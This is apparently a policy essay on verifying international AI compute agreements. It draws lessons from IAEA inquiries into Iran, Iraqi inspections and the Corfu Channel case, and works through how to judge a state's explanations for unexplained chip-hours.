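A material balance can also mislead, even when it counts physical goods such as drums. Iraq destroyed large quantities of weapons in 1991 secretly and without supervision, as UNSCOM (1999) complained, so nobody could check its later claims that they were gone. In 2003 inspectors still could not verify what had happened to about 2.2 tonnes of growth medium. Governments that favoured war treated such gaps as signs of hidden weapons, but investigators found no stockpile after the invasion. In 1995, however, a similar gap had pointed to a real weapons programme. A state that erased the logs of an illegal training run might likewise be unable to prove, years later, that it had stopped.

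The type of item bought can help test a civilian explanation, as can the amount. Large drums made little sense for hospitals, and very fast links between thousands of chips would be odd for a chatbot that runs on small groups of chips. But the tubes are a reason not to rely on this test, because buyers often ask for more than they need. An operator might buy fast links because its supplier sells them as standard or because it hopes to rent the chips to others later.

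### Evidence outside the state's control

The evidence that settled the Sverdlovsk case came from tissue samples, gravestones, widows' memories and weather data stored in Colorado, which the Soviet army had not thought to remove or could not. Meselson's team did not conduct interviews inside Compound 19.

A finished computation leaves such traces only in its outputs, its power data and records that the operator usually controls. Power data are most like the airport's wind readings, because a grid company or a foreign satellite operator may have stored them before anyone knew they would matter. But investigators could combine the wind readings with the victims' locations to identify a source, and computation has no equivalent of those locations, so old power data might show only that a building was in heavy use.

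The outputs are more promising as evidence if inspectors can get them. A model's weights can last as long as preserved tissue, from which Sahl and colleagues got a usable genome after 37 years, and inspectors could test the weights years later to see what the model can do. But a state can keep its only copy of a model on a few disks in a safe, while nobody could recall the spores once they had left the vent. Inspectors would then need someone to steal or leak the model, or the state to use it where others could examine it.

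An agreement could require network taps, meters and sealed logs, which would give the verifier evidence something like the tissue samples the pathologists kept at Sverdlovsk. These measures would have to be in place before the suspicious work started, though, whereas the Sverdlovsk outbreak left evidence without any agreement.

### Witnesses and old paperwork

Witnesses should be at least as useful for checking what compute was used for as they were for exposing Soviet biological weapons work. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the Soviet institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described a programme far larger than Western governments had suspected. Training a very large model takes many engineers, and some of them will know whether its declared civilian purpose, such as processing hospital records, is true.

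But witnesses can be wrong, and listeners may remember only part of what they say. Early émigré reports put the deaths at Sverdlovsk at about a thousand. Hoffman writes that Soviet officials deceived one another as well as foreigners, so an official could repeat the cover story sincerely. Hussein Kamel gained great credibility because his defection made Iraq admit to its biological weapons. Yet according to UNSCOM's notes of an August 1995 interview, he told UN officials that no nuclear work was continuing, adding only that the blueprints survived on microfiche. His answer could not rule out a later revival, but it fitted what investigators eventually found.

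The tubes case shows that routine work records can help an honest state support its explanation. Iraq's best evidence was correspondence between engineers who were arguing about rocket accuracy before anyone accused them of building centrifuges. Similar records for compute include chip bookings, budget requests, bug reports and messages about failed runs. A state could forge these, but a convincing set would have to match the power data, the customers' records and the memories of everyone named in it. State A would benefit from keeping such records even if no agreement requires them, since someone may ask about a job after the team has moved on. The records may persuade an inspector more easily than a government, as Iraq's minutes did in March 2003.

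## How did the IAEA judge Iran's explanations?

The IAEA, whose inspectors had accepted Iraq's account of its rockets, later spent more than a decade testing Iran's explanations. It assessed Iran's answers one at a time and recorded its view of each. No other international body has left such a full record of judging a government's account of what its work was for.

The IAEA used the term "possible military dimensions" for work that might link Iran's nuclear programme to a weapon. From 2002 the agency grew worried about undisclosed activities involving military organisations, including the design of a nuclear payload for a missile. In November 2011 it added an annex to a regular report that set out its evidence in twelve areas, from buying equipment to fitting a warhead to a missile. Much of the evidence came from other governments. The agency judged the evidence "overall, credible" because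 the sources agreed on the technical details, the people involved and the dates. According to the Washington Institute, Iran dismissed the evidence about the missile payload as "an animation game".

Ten rounds of talks between the IAEA and Iran in 2012 and 2013 produced no results. In November 2013 the two sides agreed to proceed step by step, and Iran eventually accepted eighteen practical measures. By the end of 2014 it had carried out all fifteen that concerned its declared programme. The other three concerned possible weapons work, and Iran had completed one of them by July 2015.

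That month Iran and six powers concluded a deal that limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. On the same day, Iran and the IAEA signed a road-map for settling the old questions. Iran would submit written explanations by 15 August, meetings and site visits would finish by 15 October, and the agency would deliver a final assessment by 15 December. Both sides met these deadlines. But the road-map set no standard for the answers, so Iran could complete every step without giving convincing ones.

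### Detonators for oil wells

An exploding-bridgewire detonator sends a strong pulse of current through a thin wire, which bursts and sets off the explosive. Its timing is precise enough for several to fire almost simultaneously, which an implosion bomb needs because the explosives around its core have to squeeze it evenly. The IAEA had information that Iran developed such detonators in 2002–2003, along with equipment to fire several within a microsecond.

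Iran said that its defence ministry had decided in December 2000 to develop safer detonators to prevent accidents. In May 2014 it supplied a list of five accidents, but these did not fit the dates and were unrelated to the detonator programme, according to the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015). On 15 October 2015, the last day for technical work under the road-map, Iran listed six more. These fitted the dates, but at least one did not appear to involve a detonator.

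Iran also said that its oil and gas industry wanted the detonators for cutting equipment used deep in boreholes. The agency accepted that this was "not inconsistent with specialized industry practices". But Iran said the industry identified the need in about 2007, at least four years after the work it was supposed to explain. Similarly, State A could not explain last year's chip-hours with a weather model that it began this year.

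The agency concluded that the detonators had "characteristics relevant to a nuclear explosive device" and acknowledged their growing civilian and conventional military use, neither of which shows why Iran developed them.

### The explosive initiation system

Multipoint initiation sets off an explosive at many places at once to control the shape of the shock wave. Other governments told the agency that Iran had built a hemispherical version, which would suit the core of a bomb, and had tested it on a large scale in 2003. They also pointed to a foreign specialist who had spent much of his career in another country's nuclear weapons programme. Iran confirmed that he had been in the country between 1996 and 2001 but said he was working on nanodiamonds. This explanation had some plausibility, because manufacturers can make these tiny diamonds by setting off explosives in a closed chamber.

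Iran said it had developed multipoint initiation for conventional munitions. It showed the agency devices called ring wave generators, some of which it had filled with explosives and fired. It had also tried a cylindrical arrangement for a military purpose that it would not specify, and it denied any work on a hemispherical one.

The devices were real, but little paperwork showed what Iran had wanted them to do. Iran said it had tested the generator by trial and error, taken few measurements and never defined how the device should perform. Iraq's rocket engineers, by contrast, had left committee minutes recording the reason for each change in their specifications.

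The agency found that the technology was relevant to a nuclear device "as well as to a small number of alternative applications". This finding was slightly less favourable to Iran than the one on detonators. In its conclusion, the agency did not say whether the hemispherical test had happened, although it had corrected its information about the test's location.

### The building at Parchin

The agency had information that Iran installed a large steel cylinder at the Parchin military complex in 2000 and then put up a building around it. The cylinder matched a chamber described in the foreign specialist's publications, which was designed to contain the blast from up to 70 kilograms of explosives. Such a chamber would be suitable for testing how a mock bomb core behaves when explosives compress it.

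The agency first asked to visit in February 2012. Satellite images then showed Iran covering the building, altering its outer walls, replacing part of the roof and scraping the ground over a wide area. Large amounts of liquid ran out of the building, and five other structures at the location disappeared.

When the agency's director, Yukiya Amano, finally went inside the building in September 2015, he saw no cylinder, but he did see recent refurbishment, an oddly shaped floor and a ventilation system that looked unfinished. Iran said the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives.

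The agency tested that explanation against environmental samples, which contained none of the explosives or ingredients that would have indicated long-term storage. Iran disputed the old satellite pictures with an aerial photograph of its own, so the agency bought more images from several sources. These supported the earlier signs of a large cylindrical object at the site in the summer of 2000.

The sampling result is weaker evidence than the images, because a clean-up thorough enough to remove traces of weapons work might also remove traces of stored chemicals. But Iran did the clean-up itself, and it would be odd to rebuild an ordinary chemical store while inspectors were asking to see it.

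Here the IAEA came closest to rejecting an explanation outright. It wrote that its information "does not support Iran’s statements on the purpose of the building", and that the alterations had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify anything there. It did not say what the building had been for. The samples contained two particles of processed natural uranium, which the agency thought too few to show a connection with nuclear material.

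### Computer models of a bomb

One of the twelve areas concerned computing. Other governments had told the agency that Iran modelled nuclear explosive devices on computers before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009. Iran replied that such studies had never taken place. It attributed some published papers on neutron behaviour to a researcher who had written a doctoral thesis on the subject, and showed the agency the thesis. When the agency asked about modelling of high explosives, Iran said this was conventional military work that it could not discuss.

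The agency found that the published papers shared text and some dimensions with the studies that other governments had described. Contrary to Iran's denial, it concluded that Iran had modelled a nuclear explosive device in both periods, though the calculations were "incomplete and fragmented".

The agency was able to reach that conclusion from documents and publications partly because some of the calculations are useful only for designing a nuclear explosive. Training a forbidden AI model involves no equally distinctive calculation, because training a permitted one uses the same arithmetic. A verifier with only a few leaked papers would therefore find it much harder to tell what A's computing was for.

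### The overall finding and the Board's decision

Some of the IAEA's findings favoured Iran. Iran gave the agency managed access to a uranium mine that might have supplied secret work, and what the agency learned there was consistent with Iran's declarations. The agency also decided that one indication that Iran had worked on a neutron source, which starts the chain reaction in a bomb, was weaker than it had thought. In three areas, including preparations for a nuclear test, the agency had received no new information since 2011.

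The IAEA was nevertheless fairly firm in its overall finding that Iran had carried out a range of activities relevant to a nuclear explosive "as a coordinated effort" before the end of 2003, and that some activities continued afterwards without that coordination. It found that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of certain skills. The agency had no credible indications of such activities after 2009, and none that Iran had diverted nuclear material in connection with them.

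The IAEA could be surer of its overall judgment than of its judgment on any one activity because it looked at how well all the information fitted together. If six suspicious activities each had an innocent explanation with a 70% chance of being true, and the explanations were independent, the chance that all six were true would be 0.7⁶, or about 12%. This calculation would be misleading if the suspicions all came from one set of documents that could have been forged, because they would then be true or false together. The agency had some protection against this because Iran itself confirmed much of the information about how the work was organised. Inspectors also visited two workshops that matched the descriptions in the disputed documents, although a careful forger could have described real workshops.

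World Nuclear News' *IAEA adopts final assessment on Iranian nuclear program* (2015) reported that the agency's 35-country Board of Governors adopted a resolution on the report on 15 December 2015. The resolution closed the Board's consideration of the matter. Iran's ambassador had said in October that the agency could close the file "once and for all", according to Tasnim's *IAEA Can Close ‘Past, Present Issues’ over Iran’s Nuclear Case Forever* (2015).

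### Uranium at undeclared sites

In 2018 Israel announced that it had taken an archive of Iranian nuclear documents from a warehouse in Tehran. It also publicly identified a second warehouse, in the Turquzabad district. The following year the IAEA began asking Iran about possible undeclared nuclear material at four places. It took samples at three of them and found uranium particles produced by human activity.

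The table is based on the IAEA's February 2025 report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*. Iran's later explanations come from Iran International.

| Site | What the IAEA thinks happened there | Sampling | Iran's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavisan-Shian | Drilling of a uranium metal disc to make flakes for chemical processing | Not attempted, because the site had been levelled in 2003–2004 | Too little information to resolve the issue |
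| Marivan | Explosive experiments in preparation for using neutron detectors | 2020 | A possible source for the particles, offered in 2023 |
| Varamin | Pilot plant for processing uranium ore, 1999–2003 | 2020, long after the demolition of most buildings in 2004 | No undeclared nuclear work; possible sabotage |
| Turquzabad | Storage of nuclear material, contaminated equipment or both | February 2019, about three months after scraping of the ground began | An industrial waste depot; possible sabotage |

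Iranian officials said Israel had fabricated the information behind the inquiry. The particles were harder to dismiss, because the agency had collected them itself. The particles from Turquzabad included low-enriched uranium containing uranium-236, an isotope that forms when uranium has been inside a reactor. An industrial waste depot would not normally contain such material, and the agency could not fully explain it either. It thought containers had gone from Varamin to Turquzabad, but the work it believed took place at Varamin could not account for all the types of particle.

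Iran said in June 2023 that it had "exhausted all its efforts" to discover where the particles came from. Two months later it said all the containers at Turquzabad had been dismantled there and that it would send information to prove it. By February 2025 it had not sent that information. The agency believed some containers had been taken away intact in 2018 to an unknown place. In June 2025, Iranian officials told the agency that someone had sabotaged the two sites and showed it what they called physical traces of tampering.

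### What "technically credible" meant

From 2019 onwards, the agency complained that Iran had not given "technically credible" explanations for the particles. It seems not to have published a definition of the phrase, but its treatment of the sites suggests that an explanation had to describe a source that could have produced those particular particles at that place, with enough documents or access for the agency to check.

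The IAEA called Iran's account of the depleted uranium particles at Marivan a "possible explanation" and stopped pursuing the issue without requiring proof. Diplomats said at the time that the account involved equipment from an old mine run by Soviet specialists. It explained only the particles, and the agency kept its view that Iran had carried out explosive experiments at the site.

A bare denial could not meet the standard because it left the particles unexplained. A claim of sabotage could meet it in principle, but a saboteur could have planted almost any kind of particle, so Iran needed evidence of who had entered the site, when and with what. Sabotage also would not explain why the ground at Turquzabad was scraped before the inspectors arrived.

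An explanation of compute use would similarly have to fit the measurements to be technically credible. State A might account for its 48 million unexplained chip-hours by saying that a model ran at 35% utilisation because of specific memory limits, if it also supplied code that the verifier could run. Saying only that its engineers were inefficient would not be enough.

Explanations that depend on quantities can also lose credibility when measurements improve. In 2011 inspectors noticed that several kilograms of natural uranium might be missing from the records of experiments in the 1990s at a Tehran laboratory. In its final assessment in 2015, the IAEA accepted that measurement uncertainty could explain the difference. But in 2022 inspectors checked 302.7 kilograms of uranium that Iran said had come from the laboratory, and the amounts did not match.

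Iran corrected its accounts in February 2024. The correction made the receiving plant's accounts balance, but it meant that the laboratory had sent less uranium than Iran had originally declared. By May the agency had concluded that measurement error could not explain the loss. Iran rejected the calculation and said the plant's accounts should be changed again. The agency could return to this question because some of the uranium, unlike used chip-hours, still existed.

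### From questions to a finding of non-compliance

In November 2024 the Board asked the agency for a comprehensive account of the undeclared material. The agency delivered its account on 31 May 2025, concluding that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. The sites had belonged to a structured programme that lasted until the early 2000s, and from 2009 to 2018 Turquzabad had held material or contaminated equipment left over from that programme. The agency could not tell whether the missing material had been used up, mixed with declared stocks or hidden.

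The report also contained new details about the older weapons work. According to an analysis quoted by The Jerusalem Post, it described small neutron sources made at Lavisan-Shian and tested with explosives on 15 February and 3 July 2003. Ten years before the report, Iran had told the agency that it had done no practical or theoretical work on neutron sources of that type.

In its reply, the *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General*, Iran argued that there was no evidence of diversion to military purposes and that the outstanding issues carried no proven proliferation risk. Neither argument addressed whether Iran had declared its nuclear material, which the safeguards agreement required whether or not it was building a weapon.

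On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's Board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, for a resolution finding that Iran's repeated failures to cooperate over undeclared material and activities amounted to non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. The Board also found that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted. It therefore did not have to decide what Iran had intended or exactly where each particle came from.

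Israel attacked Iran the next morning, and the United States joined on 22 June. The inspectors left, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. Iran and the IAEA agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo that September, but Iran cancelled them in November. The United States and Israel began a second campaign in February 2026.

In September 2026 the Board reported Iran to the UN Security Council by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes action by the Council as unlikely, because Russia and China opposed the referral and have vetoes. Vetoes do not apply to procedural votes, so the two countries could not stop the Council from discussing the matter. The proposal to hold a meeting passed by 11 votes to 2, according to the Iranian news site Tabnak.

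By mid-November the agency had received no information about Iran's declared nuclear material since June 2025, except at the Bushehr power plant. It had last calculated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. In a report quoted by The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*, the agency wrote that it could not rule out diversion, which is different from finding that Iran had diverted material. Iran argues that normal inspections are impossible at bombed sites under threat of further attack. Al-Manar's *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’* (2026) reports that China and Russia support that position.

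The particles at Varamin and Turquzabad remain unexplained. Most governments now care less about them than about the 440 kilograms, and further bombing or rebuilding could destroy any remaining evidence.

### Was the 2015 closure a mistake?

Iran says that the Board settled the questions about its past nuclear work in 2015 and had no right to reopen them. Deputy foreign minister Kazem Gharibabadi called the May 2025 report an "explicit contradiction" of the Board's 2015 resolution, according to Iran International. Rafael Grossi, who now heads the IAEA, replied in October 2026, according to a version of his latest report published by Tabnak. He said that the recent resolutions concerned undeclared nuclear material that the agency had identified since the 2015 report, not the issues in that report.

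Grossi's distinction holds for the missing uranium, because closing a debate about weapons research did not cancel Iran's duty to declare nuclear material. It is less convincing for the past weapons research itself, because the 2015 assessment had already discussed Marivan, neutron sources and a coordinated effort before 2004, all of which reappear in the 2025 report.

A government that wanted the nuclear deal had good reasons to accept the closure. The suspected weapons work seemed to have ended by 2009, and Iran was very unlikely to confess to it. In January 2016, as the deal took effect, Iran began to apply an additional protocol that gave inspectors wider access. The agency used that access in 2019 and 2020 to visit the sites where it found the particles. If the Board had held out for better answers in 2015, the agency might never have taken the samples that later showed how incomplete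 Iran's answers were.

Critics can reply that Iran learned it could get sanctions relief by finishing a timetable. The agency had contradicted Iran's denial of computer modelling and rejected its account of Parchin, but the Board still closed the matter. The agency later reported that Iran had nuclear material or contaminated equipment at Turquzabad at the time and kept it there until 2018. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington group long critical of Iran's programme, says in its *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025) that the agency first revealed in the May 2025 report that it thought the four sites and the missing nuclear material were directly connected.

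The wider access was probably worth more than another year of questions. But the precedent was harmful, because Iran still treats the Board's decision as a judgment of its answers.

The agency worded its later decisions more carefully. It called Lavisan-Shian and Marivan "no longer outstanding at this stage" and added that its assessments of what Iran had done there were unchanged, which let it return to both sites in the 2025 report. But it used the same label for two different reasons. Iran had offered a plausible source for the particles at Marivan, while at Lavisan-Shian it had supplied too little information and the site was gone. A compute verifier that did the same would give state A the same result whether it explained its logs or destroyed them.

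## How should an explanation be judged?

The IAEA asked Iran for "technically credible" explanations but apparently did not publish criteria for judging them. The drafters of a compute agreement could avoid this problem by writing down a test before a dispute gives any party a reason to favor a particular one.

### Five requirements

Suppose state B asks about the 48 million unexplained chip-hours and state A replies that the chips were serving customers. B can do almost nothing with that. A better reply would be that from 3 January to 2 April, 22,000 chips in two named halls ran one chat model at about 10% utilisation and produced 86 trillion tokens for 41 corporate customers. A would add that it lodged the model's fingerprint in December. B could use this reply because it meets five requirements:

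- It is specific about the chips, the dates, the model and the customers.
- A fixed the important parts before the challenge.
- The quantities add up to roughly the size of the gap.
- People whom A does not control can support it.
- It is open to refutation, because B knows what evidence would show it to be false.

Honest states will probably have most trouble with giving their account in advance, because they can't predict events such as a cooling pump failure. Routine recording helps. In Cankaya's design, the system captures and commits to the evidence separately from evaluating it, so the records exist before anyone chooses which to examine. B shouldn't dismiss an account just because A wrote it afterwards, since it can still be true.

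Quantities will rarely match exactly, so B should credit the chip-hours that A's evidence supports instead of accepting or rejecting the whole explanation. If A's records support 30 million of the 48 million chip-hours, 18 million remain unexplained. At 45% utilisation, that is enough for 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 29 times MIRI's ceiling.

An explanation that fits every possible measurement, such as a bare claim of inefficiency, fails the last requirement.

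Baker and colleagues also suggest checking whether a claimed activity fits the organisation's aims. Their example is a major AI company that says it spent $1 billion of compute on weather simulations. A mismatch like this justifies a closer look, but it is a poor reason to reject the claim, because judgements of plausibility depend so much on prior beliefs. Iraq's account of its aluminium tubes would have met most of the five requirements in March 2003, but the US government still didn't believe it.

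### The three main claims

The table applies these requirements to A's 48 million chip-hours. The fine-tuning figures assume a model with 70 billion weights and 100 billion tokens per job.

| Claim | If it is true, expect | Records A should have | Evidence outside A's control | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 0.95–4.3 trillion tokens a day for 90 days; weights that stay the same | Sealed logs of requests and answers; the model's fingerprint; invoices | Customers' payments and their own copies of answers; the verifier's taps and probes | Logged answers that the declared model can't reproduce; weights that keep changing; far too few customers |
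| Fine-tuning | 400–1,800 jobs; finished models that resemble their parents | Approvals; fingerprints of each starting model, dataset and result; contracts; the finished models | The base model's developer; public copies of its weights; customers and hosting firms abroad | Missing datasets or models; training steps that don't lead to the next checkpoint; weights unrelated to the claimed parent |
| Scientific computing | About twelve projects of four million chip-hours each; saved states that B can reproduce | Applications for computing time; scheduling logs; code; saved states | Published forecasts and papers; collaborators abroad; public copies of the programs | Saved states that don't follow from one another; heavy matrix arithmetic in a conventional weather simulation; a "protein model" that answers questions in English |

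Most of the outside evidence shows only that some work of the claimed kind took place, not how many chips it needed. B can work out that number by re-running samples, but only if the records are genuine. B therefore needs both kinds of evidence for each claim.

A may well give a mixed answer, such as 30 million chip-hours of inference and 18 million of science. B should then judge each part separately and check that A hasn't counted any chip-hour twice.

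### How far should a test result change B's mind?

Suppose a verifier finds 10,000 anomalies in a year and 1% of them are violations. It has a test that catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of innocent cases. The test will flag 95 of the 100 violations, but also 495 of the 9,900 innocent cases. A flagged case is therefore a violation only about 16% of the time:

> 95 ÷ (95 + 495) ≈ 16%

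That justifies a question but not an accusation. A case the test doesn't flag is very likely innocent, since only about one in 1,900 such cases is a violation.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that 1% of anomalies are violations, and nobody knows the real figure. If it were 20%, the same flag would mean an 83% chance of a violation. Two governments could agree about the test and still disagree about how likely it is that A committed a violation, because one trusted A more to begin with.

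Evidence that supports A works the same way in reverse. Suppose other intelligence has led B to put the chance of a violation at 10%. B re-runs 60 random segments of A's log. By the sampling formula given earlier, a log in which 5% of the segments are false would pass 4.6% of the time. Suppose an honest log passes 98% of the time, with the occasional failure from a hardware fault. Out of 1,000 such cases, about five of the 100 violators would pass, as would 882 of the 900 honest states:

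> 4.6 ÷ (4.6 + 882) ≈ 0.5%

If A passes, B's estimate should fall from 10% to about 0.5%. If A fails, it should rise to about 84%.

But the 4.6% assumes that a violator can't forge the log. If one violator in five can forge a log that passes as often as an honest one, a pass reduces B's estimate only to 2.6%. Re-running another 60 segments brings it to 2.2%, and further sampling would not lower it, because nearly all the violators who still pass are good forgers.

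A weaker test of different evidence would help more. Suppose B compares A's claim with payment records from foreign banks, and that 90% of honest states and 30% of violators would pass this test, with the same 30% rate for violators who forge evidence. B's estimate of the chance that A is a violator would fall from 2.6% to 0.9%. Similarly, a log, a power reading and a staff report count as three separate pieces of evidence only if A could not have altered all of them together.

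Correlation can also hurt honest states. If one software update changes how A's chips round numbers, dozens of segments may fail for a single innocent reason. B should find out why the first few failed before it counts the rest against A.

### Who has to prove what?

An agreement should presume that states comply. Compute accounting will reveal gaps at almost every large data centre, and a state that had to prove its innocence each time would have time for little else. If B questions A's accounts, B should have to show that a gap exists, how large it is and how it did the calculation. A would then have a duty to explain the gap and produce records. B would still have to persuade whoever decides the case, but it could use A's failure to provide any of these as evidence.

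The case of the mines in Albanian waters, mentioned earlier, is a precedent for this arrangement. The mines killed 44 sailors on two British destroyers near the Greek island of Corfu in October 1946, and Albania said it had known nothing about them. Britain could hardly prove otherwise without access to Albania's coastal posts or government files. The International Court of Justice (1949), in *The Corfu Channel Case*, decided that other states may call on a state in Albania's position to explain, and that it can't simply plead ignorance. Up to a point, it may also have to say what it has done to find out. But control of the waters did not by itself prove that Albania knew about the mines, and it did not shift the burden of proof.

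The judges instead relaxed the rules on evidence. Because Albania had exclusive control of its territory, they allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". The inferences still had to leave "no room for reasonable doubt".

Some of the evidence came from Albania's own behaviour. It had watched the strait closely enough to fire towards British cruisers in May 1946. When the British navy found the minefield in November, Albania protested about the British ships but not the mines. Greece appointed a commission to investigate the explosions, while Albania opened no inquiry.

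The rest came from an experiment. On a moonless night in January 1949, the court's naval experts had a small, blacked-out motor ship with no funnel or wheelhouse sail past an Albanian look-out post. Observers heard its engine from 1,800 metres away and could see it from up to about 1,900 metres. The minelayers would have passed within about 500 metres of the coast and needed at least two hours to lay the mines. The court ruled against Albania by eleven votes to five.

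The experiment was persuasive because it tested Albania's explanation under the conditions most favourable to it. B could do the same by recalculating the gap with the lowest utilisation that A's records support. If millions of chip-hours are still missing, inefficiency can't be the whole explanation.

Judge Zoričić was not convinced, pointing out that nobody knew when the mines were laid or what the weather was like that night. He also thought that Albania's odd conduct proved little, because its government was new and had no experience of international practice. A compute verifier should keep this second objection in mind, since a ministry that has never had to explain a data centre may answer badly even if it has nothing to hide.

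Britain also claimed that Albania had colluded with Yugoslavia to lay the mines. A former Yugoslav naval officer testified that he had seen crews load mines onto two ships, which left port a few days before the explosions, but the court said that so grave a charge required more certainty. A compute agreement could similarly require stronger evidence to find a false declaration than to find an unexplained gap, and stronger evidence still to find a forbidden training run. MIRI's draft does the opposite when it presumes that an unauthorised run above the ceiling was an attempt to build superintelligence.

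Britain also kept secrets in the case, refusing to show the court certain naval orders. The judges declined to infer from this that the ships had been sent to spy on Albania's coast. They relied on what the ships had done, which worked because warships are visible. But a verifier that drew no conclusion from a refusal to show logs would often have no other evidence.

How much B should infer from a refusal depends on how often honest states would refuse. Suppose B again starts with a 10% estimate that the other state is violating the agreement, and 60% of violators would refuse to open their records. If 20% of honest states would also refuse, to protect military or commercial secrets, a refusal raises B's estimate to only 25%. If the agreement protects secrets well enough that only 2% of honest states would refuse, a refusal raises it to 77%. Better protection for secrets therefore makes it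 harder for violators to use secrecy as an excuse.

The case also limits how B may gather its own evidence. In November 1946 the British navy swept the channel against Albania's express wishes, partly because it feared that someone would remove the mines. The court relied on what the sweep had found but ruled unanimously that the sweep had violated Albania's sovereignty. State B could likewise be right about what A's logs contain and still break the law by hacking into A's servers to copy them. A compute agreement should therefore require a state to preserve all relevant records from the moment it receives a challenge.

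### Can a state prove a negative?

The party being inspected may object that it can't prove it did not train a forbidden model. However much it shows inspectors, they can always say that the training happened somewhere else. Iraq had this problem in 2003 with the weapons it had destroyed in secret.

For chips that the verifier already knows about, the best reply is that A only has to show what the chips were used for. A chip-hour spent on a weather forecast cannot also have been spent on training. Because a data centre has a limited number of chip-hours, A can rule out a large secret training run by accounting for nearly all of them.

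Explaining nearly all of the chip-hours may still not be enough. If A accounts for 99% of the chip-hours at its 100,000-chip site over 90 days, the other 1% could provide about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 45% utilisation. Those unexplained chip-hours would be too few for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP but enough for one at MIRI's ceiling.

The objection is much stronger for undeclared data centres, because A can't open a building that doesn't exist. B should have to point to a location, a shipment of chips or some other concrete lead before A owes it an answer.

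The International Court of Justice dealt with a similar objection in *Ahmadou Sadio Diallo* (2010), a case about a Guinean businessman whom the Democratic Republic of the Congo had arrested and expelled. Whoever alleges a fact must normally prove it, but the court wrote that this rule is not absolute. In a passage quoted on IHRDA's site for African human rights cases, it explained that someone who says an authority denied him his procedural rights can't generally be expected to prove that the authority didn't provide them. The authority can usually produce documents that show what it did.

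The operator of a data centre is in a similar position to that authority. But according to the judgment, a missing document doesn't always mean that a duty was neglected, because some duties produce no paperwork and records can disappear with time. An agreement should specify which records a state has to keep and for how long. Within that period, A would have to explain any missing record. After that, B could still use other evidence but couldn't treat a missing record as evidence against A.

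### Whistleblowers and staff interviews

People who did the work can often say what it was for. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These totals leave out many others who might notice a violation, such as maintenance crews and suppliers' staff.

Suppose 200 people know about a forbidden run and each has a 1% chance of reporting it within a year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 87%. With 20 people, it is 18%. Real employees don't decide independently, because the same threats or loyalties may keep them all quiet. A state that means to cheat would choose a small, loyal team and tell each member as little as possible.

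The absence of whistleblower reports is therefore weak evidence that A is complying. If B starts with a 10% estimate that A is in violation and hears nothing for a year, its estimate should fall to about 1.5% if a violation would have needed 200 people, but only to 8% if it would have needed 20. Even these reductions assume that a whistleblower could reach the verifier.

A state can watch its employees' homes and computers, so Baker and colleagues recommend in-person meetings. The operator would regularly send relevant staff to a building that the verifier has secured. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that a long visit didn't give anyone away. The verifier would also have to check that it was meeting the right people, perhaps by comparing them with lists of published authors or asking questions that only someone in that job could answer.

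An employee may not know that the operator has lied unless she sees what it declared. Baker and colleagues describe a low-tech way to show her. The operator loads the relevant code and its record of how it divided the chips among projects onto an ordinary computer. She reads them while representatives of both sides sit in the room, unable to see the screen. If she spent March on a project that isn't in the record, she can report the omission. The verifier takes away only a fingerprint of the files, to check that they match those the operator declared elsewhere.

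Interviews are useful even when staff don't want to report anything. If A says it served a chatbot from two halls, an inspector could ask several engineers separately about the worst outage in February and compare their answers with the sealed logs. People who have rehearsed a false account may not have agreed on such details. But honest people forget things too, so a wrong date should count for little. It is much more suspicious if an engineer can't describe the service she supposedly ran for three months.

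Paying whistleblowers can encourage reports. Baker and colleagues cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which awarded whistleblowers $600 million in 2023 and pays them 10–30% of the fines their information helps to secure. Rewards could also tempt people to invent violations, so Baker and colleagues would pay only when other evidence confirms the report. A single witness should be treated as the court treated the Yugoslav officer in the Corfu case. It sent experts to the port he had named but did not convict on his word.

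AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* goes further and proposes permanent inspectors inside AI companies, who would use the companies' own monitoring systems and watch employees work. They could notice a false purpose while the work was going on and check rules that chip-level sensors can't, such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research by themselves. The article acknowledges that this would also open the companies to auditors from rival countries. Intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories would almost certainly refuse such inspections.

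All of these methods will weaken if AI systems take over more of the engineering, because fewer people will know what the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues mention the idea of requiring AI systems that do this work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A cheating state would have to remove that behaviour or never build it in, and the people who did so could become witnesses.

### Responses to an unclear answer

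After all this, B may still think A's explanation is only probably true. Baker and colleagues list five responses of increasing severity, so that B doesn't have to choose between dropping the matter and accusing A of a breach.

The mildest response is to ask for clarification. Some earlier arms-control researchers favoured a permanent commission of experts for this, because it can deal with misunderstandings and technical violations promptly. Such a commission asks questions routinely, so its questions are less likely to look like accusations than a foreign minister's. In the first example, a flagged case has a 16% chance of being a violation, so most flagged cases should go no further than a request for clarification.

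If the answer doesn't resolve the question, the verifier can open a focused investigation of one site, project or team. It might re-run 800 segments instead of 60, or interview everyone who worked on the job. The IAEA does something similar when it makes a nuclear plant retake its whole inventory. This is slow, and the expense gives operators a reason to keep good records.

A more intrusive investigation reduces confidentiality. A test that had returned only "yes" or "no" might report which job failed and why, or inspectors might read the code. Baker and colleagues propose increasing access gradually, starting with the operator's most relevant employees. They warn that even a few kilobytes of output could reveal a valuable algorithm or some private data. War on the Rocks calls for systems that separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, but says it is still conjecture whether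 anyone can build them to withstand a hostile state.

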